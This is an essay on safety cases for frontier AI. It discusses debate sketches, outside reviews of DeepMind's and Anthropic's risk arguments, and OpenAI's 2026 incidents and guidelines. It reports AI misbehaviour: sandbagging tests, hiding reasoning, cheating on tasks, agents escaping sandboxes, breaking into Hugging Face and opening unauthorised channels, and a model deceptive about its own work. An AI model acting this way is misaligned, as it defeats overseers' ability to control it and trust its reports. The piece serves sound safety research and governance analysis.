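Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) treat many of these difficulties as open research questions in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*. The accompanying blog post by Buhl and colleagues gives a short list: how to word the top claim, which notation suits frontier AI, how to quantify confidence in an argument, how far test results generalise, how much anyone can rely on capability tests, and whether future models might sandbag them. A regulator could decide the wording and the notation, but the other questions need research. Buhl and colleagues are optimistic that writing more sketches and templates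 will solve many of them, though this will probably help more with identifying the gaps than with filling them.

### A sketch with blank boxes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, are unusually open about such gaps. They imagine a slightly superhuman model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. Because the model is capable of harm, they argue mainly that training has made it honest. During training, two AI debaters argue over an answer. One breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. A simulated human judge settles the smallest questions, and the developer rewards the debaters accordingly, aiming to make honesty the best strategy.

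The safety case needs four claims:

1. The model has learned to play the game well.
2. A model that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small after release, because the developer keeps training the model in the same way.
4. Mistakes at this rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues place the model in an offline data centre. It works there for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. They require ρk to be small compared with what is at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions before the next round of training. If no decision can lose more than 0.001% of what is at stake and the developer retrains the model after every 100 decisions, the loss between rounds cannot exceed 0.1%.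 The condition fails if a single decision could cause a catastrophe, however often the developer retrains the model.

The first claim has the largest gap. A model might avoid trying certain winning strategies during training so that the developer never reinforces them. For example, it might withhold good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. The developer needs evidence that this has not happened, but Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to get robust evidence. They are also unsure how to show that small errors in the probabilities do not change the final answer, so they leave that evidence box in their diagram blank.

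In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the information gap was smaller or absent. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently make a strong argument from their sketch.

A part of the template that a developer openly leaves blank is still useful to a regulator, because a reviewer can see where the argument fails and refuse to accept the case.

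### The York critique

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York have a more basic complaint, which is that these templates justify a finished model when they should guide its design. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft did not crash in testing. They think an AI developer should likewise be working on its safety case when it chooses its training data, which it could alter to limit what the model learns about chemical or biological weapons. It should also consider the risks of a new model design before building it, for example if the design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

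Another York paper, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of what they want. It describes an AI system that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in the dose of one drug can seriously harm a patient. The original model recommended such a change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The engineers retrained the model with information about the relative change in dose and a training objective that included a penalty for large dose changes. The figure fell to 8%, still more than twice the doctors' rate.

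"BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues want a single safety case to cover the ethical trade-offs, the wider system in which people use a model, and the model itself. They point out that a model does not cause harm alone. Building a biological weapon, for example, also requires intent and materials, so safeguards outside the model count too. However, they agree that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. For general-purpose models, they adapt Clymer and colleagues' types of argument.

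The researchers who wrote these templates also see a role for safety cases during development. Goemans and colleagues' template is for release decisions, but they expect safety cases for more capable systems to also inform decisions on whether to start or continue training. Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework for decisions about continuing training. In their blog post, Buhl and colleagues describe engineers consulting an evolving safety case while deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing from a bank.

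Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of this work but find it thin. They object to Hilton and colleagues' idea of a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They suggest instead that a well-run company matters more as systems become more capable.

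The critique is largely right about the cyber template. If a model did too well on the proxy tasks, the template would not help the developer decide what to change. The critique fits the debate sketch much less well, because the sketch's argument centers on how the developer trains the model.

The York approach is also hard to apply to frontier models. Habli and colleagues admit that designing for safety is perhaps one of the hardest goals to achieve with these models, and suggest applying it to how people use them. In their example on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Feakins and colleagues accept that there is too much training data for a developer to remove the relevant knowledge completely. They turn to further training and guardrails, which developers already use.

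An engineer can calculate much of the effect of strengthening a fan blade beforehand, but a developer who removes documents about dangerous viruses from the training data has to train the model and test it to find out what information about them it can still produce. Thinking about safety earlier should lead to better decisions, but the evidence would still come largely from tests of the finished model, with the weaknesses described above.

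A regulator could adopt part of the York proposal without waiting for better tests, by requiring a developer to submit a first version of its safety case before training starts and to record every later change. An inspector could check the dates without understanding the argument, and a reviewer could see whether the developer had ever changed the model because of the safety case.

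## What outside reviewers found in developers' safety cases

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published arguments that particular models of theirs were safe, and outside reviewers have examined those arguments in detail. No regulator took part, but the reviewers did much of the work a regulator would have to do if the law required safety cases.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

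In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Barrett and colleagues reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and describe it as having two branches.

In the first branch, Phuong and colleagues argue that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. It would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The model would need only basic situational awareness, which roughly means that it knows and can use facts about itself and the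 setting it runs in.

In the second branch, they argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. Their evidence is that the model solved two of five stealth tests and two of eleven situational awareness tests, according to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). In one stealth test, the model had to cover up something it was not supposed to do. In most of the awareness tests, it could finish the task only if it noticed that a configuration file was restricting it and changed the file.

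If severe harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe, which makes the argument fairly robust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 80% sure the model lacks the stealth and, independently, 80% sure it lacks the awareness. She can then be 96% sure it lacks at least one (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). But if either ability alone were enough for severe harm, the model would have to lack both to be safe, and she could be only 64% sure of that (0.8 × 0.8). The claim that severe harm requires both abilities therefore matters as much as the test results.

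### Four person-months of review

Six reviewers each worked on the case for about a day a week over three months, a total they put at roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, the method for assessing confidence described earlier, and set out to show that the system was unsafe. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

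Barrett and colleagues praise the safety case for its clear argument and for listing some reasons the argument might fail. Many of the faults they found were omissions. For example, DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and in other work it had left that question to society. Society may be the right judge, but without a definition nobody can check whether a model could cause severe harm. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, a single incident that costs over $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands.

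DeepMind also did not say whether its claim covered the model alone or included the tools, memory and monitors around it. The reviewers sketched a plausible internal system with eleven components, of which DeepMind's tests covered only the model. The other components could supply abilities the model lacks. For example, a prompt might tell the model where it is running, and software that chains together many harmless-looking steps might get past monitors that check each step separately.

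The deployment setting was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs products that billions of people use, so a mistake in a Google-wide deployment could do far more damage.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth or situational awareness on the test tasks. They found only weak support for the claims the safety case needed, which were that the model lacked these abilities in actual use.

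The number of tests made the evidence look stronger than it was. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were versions of the configuration-file task. Suppose a model with situational awareness would fail such a task 30% of the time because it uses software tools poorly. If the nine tests were independent, it would fail all of them only about once in 50,000 tries (0.3⁹). If their results were perfectly correlated, it would fail all of them 30% of the time. The true probability is probably somewhere between these figures, but the reviewers thought there were effectively only about three distinct tests.

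Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. In a test of whether models could steer people towards bad decisions, current models succeeded 35–56% of the time without anyone noticing, which if anything counts against the claim.

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety case. DeepMind had already noted ten of them, including that a model might act too fast for human overseers and that companies might reduce oversight to save money. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

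It is unclear whether DeepMind relied on the safety case when it approved the model for use or produced it only as research. The company cited it in the model card, the public summary issued with a model, but later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Barrett and colleagues could not tell which it was, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was only research, some of the omissions are easier to excuse.

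The review also came too late to affect the models it was about. DeepMind's safety case covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors that followed within four months, and the reviewers published almost a year after the case appeared. Even four months may have been too long, because situational awareness makes a model more useful and developers are working to increase it.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

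The first branch of DeepMind's safety case includes the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence for this, but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They looked for counter-examples instead.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Ordinary checks failed at both companies, so the faulty software got through without anyone needing exceptional stealth.

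The CrowdStrike outage is a counterexample to the premise as written, because people under ordinary oversight caused a loss well above $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that the outage did not "significantly harm humanity", its description of severe harm elsewhere, but it would then have to define that level of harm. Knight Capital's loss is not a counterexample, because it was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold.

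Both examples were accidents, so neither settles whether a scheming model would need the stealth of the most capable humans. They show that one bad change can get past a company's checks, and a saboteur could try to disguise a deliberate fault as an honest mistake. But companies release far more harmless updates than disastrous ones, and a saboteur would have to know which fault would get through.

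Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, may be a better example because a trader there set out to deceive the people overseeing him. The French bank lost almost €5 billion in 2008 after he hid his positions from its controls. It is debatable whether his stealth was at the top human level.

The CrowdStrike example is a stronger objection to DeepMind's top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The claim does not mention scheming, so it also covers accidents. A model with permission to send out software updates could repeat CrowdStrike's mistake without stealth or situational awareness. DeepMind could limit the claim to scheming, as the reviewers recommend, but accidents would then need a separate case.

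### Three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. They are not meant to prove that the model will cause severe harm.

The counter-case about testing starts from sandbagging, which DeepMind had acknowledged as a limitation but not ruled out. A model that fails an awareness test may lack awareness or may have it and not act on it, and the test result would look the same. The reviewers add that engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that can cause severe harm. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, a developer would need about three billion tests in a row without a failure.

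This is probably the strongest of the three, but if a regulator accepted it in full, a developer could hardly release a capable model on the strength of an inability argument based on tests. The one-in-a-billion figure comes from industries whose engineers understand their designs much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

In the counter-case about human oversight, the reviewers argue that models differ from employees because they work faster, can produce more than anyone has time to review, and run in many copies that share the same faults. People who watch the models get tired of false alarms and come to trust the models too much. If models also write the code for the monitors, a misaligned model could weaken the oversight meant to catch its successors.

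The last counter-case is that DeepMind offered evidence about the model but none about the company. Safety-critical industries expect both, including evidence of how a company controls changes between versions and who can stop a release. An evaluation of one version of Gemini is weak evidence about the next unless someone controls the changes between them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments three times and had much more access than DeepMind's reviewers did. Anthropic's documents, which it calls risk reports, consist of claims, arguments and evidence, much like a safety case. The first two reviews covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

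Anthropic's first report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, considered nine ways a model could help bring about a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The report therefore combined inability arguments with a trustworthiness argument.

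Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage risk report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), along with an internal team's review of it, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. Anthropic staff also answered questions in writing and on calls. To check for misrepresentation, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it managed to interview only one before publishing. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

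METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low. It objected mainly to Anthropic's reliance on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model might learn to hide a bad motive, or to recognise a test, without writing about it. METR thought this unlikely to make Opus 4 dangerous, because the model's abilities were limited.

METR gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or scheming. Such penalties could teach a model to hide those thoughts. Anthropic first answered that there had been only a negligible amount of training pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

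An earlier draft of this review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

### Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which is about Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but this time it had two major objections. First, it thought the model might have recognised many of the alignment tests as artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected the results. Second, METR had seen misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR marked itself as "uncertain" about Anthropic's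 claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that, with better software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of the 16 had at first given answers suggesting that it could or probably would, and changed their minds only after Anthropic contacted them. METR worried that this contact might have pressured them.

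Anthropic revised the report within a week of receiving METR's draft. The revisions allowed METR to drop two significant and six minor issues, but the two major objections remained. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) returned to the survey. Anthropic had argued in that section that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. This time METR obtained the survey questions and found that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%.

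METR also learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer. In the original version of the review, METR (2026) treats this as a significant issue. METR had missed it in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, and the error was found only because somebody looked at the same evidence again.

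METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report did not contain enough evidence to show it. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It changed its view because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. A regulator reviewing the model before release would not have had the evidence from public use.

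Under safety-case regulation, a regulator would judge the safety case, and the developer would have the burden of proof. METR's finding would therefore have been a reason to reject the case, even though METR thought the model was safe in this respect. The developer could have resubmitted with better evidence, but that would have caused a delay.

Anthropic has since published more reports, including one on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Three days later it corrected the text to make clear that testers had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. The correction is listed at the front of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR does not appear to have published a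 review of either report.

### What access and independence were worth

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6: sabotage | Claude Opus 4.6: automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Barrett and colleagues | METR | METR | METR |
| Access | Published documents and one clarification | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, calls | Unredacted report, an internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, monitoring results |
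| Developer's power over the review | Could comment on a draft | Checked it for confidential material | Could veto publication | Could veto publication |
| Time | About four person-months over three months | About ten weeks | Three weeks | About seven weeks |
| Verdict | Important gaps in the case | Risk very low | Risk very low, with two major objections | Risk very low, but the evidence in the report was inadequate |
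| Known effect | None | Anthropic revised the report | Anthropic revised the report | METR expected a revision |

METR does not publish its staff hours, so its effort is hard to compare with the four person-months spent reviewing the Gemini case. The Gemini reviewers produced a single round of comments in that time, and some of them had never worked on safety cases before. They also spent part of the time filling gaps in the case, such as working out for themselves how the system might cause harm. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

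Access let METR learn that training might have affected the model's written reasoning, and that an automated scan for bad incentives in training had failed on 4% of the training tasks. No outsider could have learned either from published documents. But access also made the outcome harder for others to check, because METR withdrew or downgraded several objections based on private answers that do not appear in Anthropic's report. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of those answers.

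Under the conditions of access, Anthropic could have vetoed either of the 2026 reviews. METR says it wants developers to be able only to redact future reviews. Even an unused veto may lead a reviewer to soften a criticism. Anthropic did allow METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared.

DeepMind's reviewers had more freedom, but they had an interest in the method they used. Robin Bloomfield, who helped design the review, is one of the two inventors of Assurance 2.0, and the paper on the review presents it as a successful use of that method. This is a reason for caution about the reviewers' conclusion that their method was valuable. The faults they found are still real, and readers can check for themselves that DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm.

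Barrett and colleagues asked whether the argument was complete, while METR also asked whether the conclusion was true and used other evidence to decide. The harsher verdict on DeepMind therefore does not mean that Gemini was the more dangerous model. No second team independently reviewed any of these arguments, so nobody can estimate how many faults the reviewers missed. Such an estimate was possible with Greenwell's two readers.

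None of the reviews is known to have changed a decision to release a model. METR's reviews improved Anthropic's reports, and METR also recommended some changes in practice, including that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%. A company can revise a report's wording in a few days, but withdrawing a model that customers already use is harder.

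Both developers also chose to publish their safety cases, so these are probably better than average. A company with a weaker argument could have kept it private, and the DeepMind reviewers worry that public criticism may discourage others from sharing theirs. But developers might put more work into a safety case if a release depended on it.

METR has also assessed risks itself instead of reviewing a company's argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This approach covers companies that have not published a safety case, and METR can choose which dangers to look for. The drawback is that developers no longer have to make the safety argument themselves.

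### Would a checklist have caught the same faults?

The table below pairs each of ten faults from these reviews with an item that a regulator might plausibly have put on a checklist.

| Fault | Checklist item | Would an inspector have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind did not define severe harm | The document states the size of harm it covers | Yes |
| DeepMind did not describe the system or its setting | The document lists the system's components, users and permissions | Yes |
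| DeepMind cited threat modelling and examples that its paper did not contain | All cited evidence is attached | Yes |
| DeepMind left ten known defeaters without an estimate of the risk | Each known defeater has a risk estimate and a named person who accepts it | Yes |
| Nine of DeepMind's eleven awareness tests measured much the same thing | The developer ran at least ten tests | No |
| DeepMind assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | No obvious item | No |
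| Anthropic understated the training pressure on written reasoning | The developer confirms that there was no such pressure | Only by checking the answer |
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one | The reported totals match the raw answers | Yes |
| The lowest answer in Anthropic's survey covered everything from 0 to 50% | The developer surveyed at least 15 employees | No |
| Opus 4.6 may have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests | The developer measured how often the model recognised a test | Only the missing measurement |

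An inspector would have caught five of the ten problems outright, without knowing much about AI. The checklist works well when something is missing or miscounted, but badly when the evidence exists and does not support the conclusion. It can even encourage weak evidence. An item requiring at least ten tests would have rewarded DeepMind for running nine versions of the same one.

Even the five successes are limited. DeepMind could have satisfied the first item by defining severe harm as a loss of $1 trillion, and the inspector would have had no grounds to object. These items are also easy to write after reading the reviews. Someone drafting the checklist in early 2025 might have thought of the definition and the system description, which engineers in other industries already expect, but would probably not have thought of the missing survey answer.

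Checklists are better than safety cases at catching some failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. An argument about the classifier's accuracy would not have helped, but an inspector who regularly checked that each classifier was running where it should might have found the gap much sooner.

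A regulator could use a checklist to decide whether a safety case is ready for review. Most of the items are already in Barrett and colleagues' recommendations to developers, which include stating the decision the case supports, the model version, how long the case is valid and what changes would invalidate it. An inspector could return an incomplete case within days, and the reviewers could use their four person-months to assess the argument.

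## How developers use safety cases in their own decisions

A developer's own safety case could affect its decisions more than an outside review does, because the company can read it before it decides. Whether it does depends on who has to approve the safety case and what happens if they refuse.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Of the three best-known frameworks, Google DeepMind's gives safety cases the most definite role. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One is the ability to help a group with few resources make a biological weapon that could kill a great many people. Once a model reaches such a level, an internal governance body must judge its safety case adequate before the company releases it externally. Version 3.0 extended these reviews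 to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

So a fixed threshold determines whether a developer has to write a safety case, and people then judge the argument. A model below every level does not need one, so the rule depends heavily on the capability tests that put it there. Google DeepMind also left itself room to go ahead. In the previous version of its framework, from February 2025, it wrote only that it might put a model on hold if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar.

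Anthropic promised more in its May 2025 policy than it does now. It publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy also said that if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case", effectively a safety case, that misalignment did not pose an unacceptable risk.

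In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic relies on published roadmaps and on risk reports like those METR reviewed. It also weakened its promise to pause development. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In that case, Anthropic could report that its safeguards were inadequate and continue development. This is close to the risk reporting that Clymer now recommends for the near term.

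OpenAI built its framework on capability thresholds. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" capability as one that could open new routes. The company promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* itself, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Because someone has to argue that the risk is sufficiently small, the framework already allowed for something like a safety case.

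In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices match new legal requirements, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework. Much of the text dated back to 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

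### From the Hugging Face break-in to the guidelines

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in internal tests of hacking ability got round restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. They exploited weaknesses in shared research systems, set up unauthorised channels to communicate, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* gives a short account. On 20 September, another OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment where it was training.

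Nine days later OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which its *Research and releases* page lists as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI wants developers to submit a structured safety argument before they begin a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Several senior managers should review the argument, each with the power to veto the run. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, these managers are the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

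The managers responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This resembles the British military's practice of having a named person sign the safety case. However, it could lead managers to label incidents as something else if they expect incidents to count against them. The research head is also one of the people judging whether the run should go ahead, despite wanting it to.

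OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

This is nearly the reverse of Google DeepMind's rule, which applies to models about to be deployed. It is closer to what Feakins and colleagues at York asked for, but reinforcement learning comes late in training. An argument written then is too late to affect the choice of the text from which the model learned most of what it knows.

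### Arguments and controls

Much of what OpenAI recommends could go straight into a checklist. The table sorts some of the main recommendations by whether an inspector could confirm that a developer follows them without judging an argument.

| Recommendation | Could an inspector tick it off? |
|---|---|
| Store records of what the agents did where nobody can alter them | Yes |
| Keep automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning | Yes |
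| Pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | Yes |
| Give several senior managers a veto | Yes, but not whether they used it well |
| Block a run if the model recognises tests too often | Yes, once somebody has chosen the limit |
| Have staff set out beforehand how the run could go wrong | Only that they did it |
| Account completely for the risk that remains | No |

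The rule about graders addresses the danger METR raised with Anthropic, that training might teach a model to keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

A safety case differs from a list of controls in the last two rows. Asking staff how a run could fail is a search for defeaters, and an account of the remaining risk must give a reason to think the list of dangers is complete. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praises the guidelines but worries about listing dangers in this way. He doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants prevented or abandoned attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents, which would give the company many more failures to learn from.

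None of the headings Mowshowitz lists sets an acceptable level of risk. Buhl and colleagues want the top claim to be about an outcome, so by their standard this is a serious omission. Without such a claim, the three managers could all approve a run with different ideas of what "safe enough" meant. The controls are still worth having, because an unalterable record of what agents did makes any later argument easier to check and would help an investigator even if the safety case turned out to be wrong.

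### An approved safety case for every job

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's access to models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. Before the model produces any output, the software that runs it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests.

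At this point the safety case has become a checklist item, because a job either has an approved one or doesn't. How useful that check is depends on what the safety cases contain. When Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024, it warned that a full one "could easily be hundreds of pages long". Researchers can't write that much for every experiment, so presumably either the documents are short or many jobs share one. Sharing would be sensible for similar experiments, but someone then has to notice when the existing argument doesn't cover a new experiment.

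OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". A model now needs one safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it knows least about a model's alignment, and more on alignment as the model gains access to the outside world. This order is reasonable, but the safety argument has to change at each stage, because evidence that a sandbox holds is of no use once the model has left it.

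OpenAI is less clear about who has the final word. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. "May be" could mean that the group sees only the hard cases, or that it sees whatever managers choose to send. OpenAI also says that its new requirements, which include safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment, slow down its releases, but outsiders cannot tell which of the two causes the delay.

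CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to stop a job. The number of safety cases that managers have rejected would be even more informative. If managers approve every case, the requirement may provide safety only on paper, although researchers might also have improved weak arguments before submitting them. OpenAI has agreed to show some of its safety-case documents to Transluce, an outside research group, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

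### What stopped the work

Developers held back work several times in 2026, and the reasons they gave suggest how much safety cases had to do with it.

| What the company held back | Reason it gave | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that the Astra model might be Critical | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
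| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | The sandbox escape on 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Cancelled |
| Anthropic: first-stage training of new frontier models | A decision it called independent of any incident | Six weeks |

A fixed threshold influenced OpenAI's response in August. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development for a Critical model, and on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might be one. It then extended its strictest monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. But the threshold alone did not determine the response. The evidence was preliminary, so someone had to decide that "might be" was enough, and the break-in at Hugging Face had already shown that the safeguards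 were too weak.

Most of the halted jobs had to wait until their computing environments met new security requirements, which is how a checklist works. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that people could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). But OpenAI held back the largest run to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This at least puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, as a safety case should. It is not public whether anyone wrote that evidence up as an argument before the run began on 28 August.

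The work stopped in September after the model found a gap in the network settings and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*), and a staff member acknowledged it. But the run did not stop automatically, as staff had expected it to, which OpenAI said led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later (NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*).

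Since August, OpenAI had expected staff to pause a job if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If this rule covered the run, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. A reviewer reading a safety case that cited the rule would have had no reason to doubt that staff would follow it, but an inspector could have found the problem in an afternoon by staging a drill.

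The remedies only partly address the failure. An automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts would not have helped, because somebody had acknowledged this one. Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a person or monitoring system deciding to stop the job, but most of the delay in September seems to have come before that decision.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It had published its guidelines two days earlier and was already putting them into practice, so the restart may have been the first big decision it made with a safety case. The published accounts do not establish whether it was.

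The cancelled release is the most interesting of the five decisions because this time a company gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests because GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes continued without the user's permission or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe (CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This was not the model that had escaped on 20 September.

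A safety case under the new guidelines almost certainly did not stop this release, because the guidelines do not cover releases and OpenAI published them on 29 September, the day after it announced the decision. A capability threshold did not stop it either, since deception is not one of the framework's tracked capabilities and OpenAI had already begun to release GPT-6 Astra, a Critical model.

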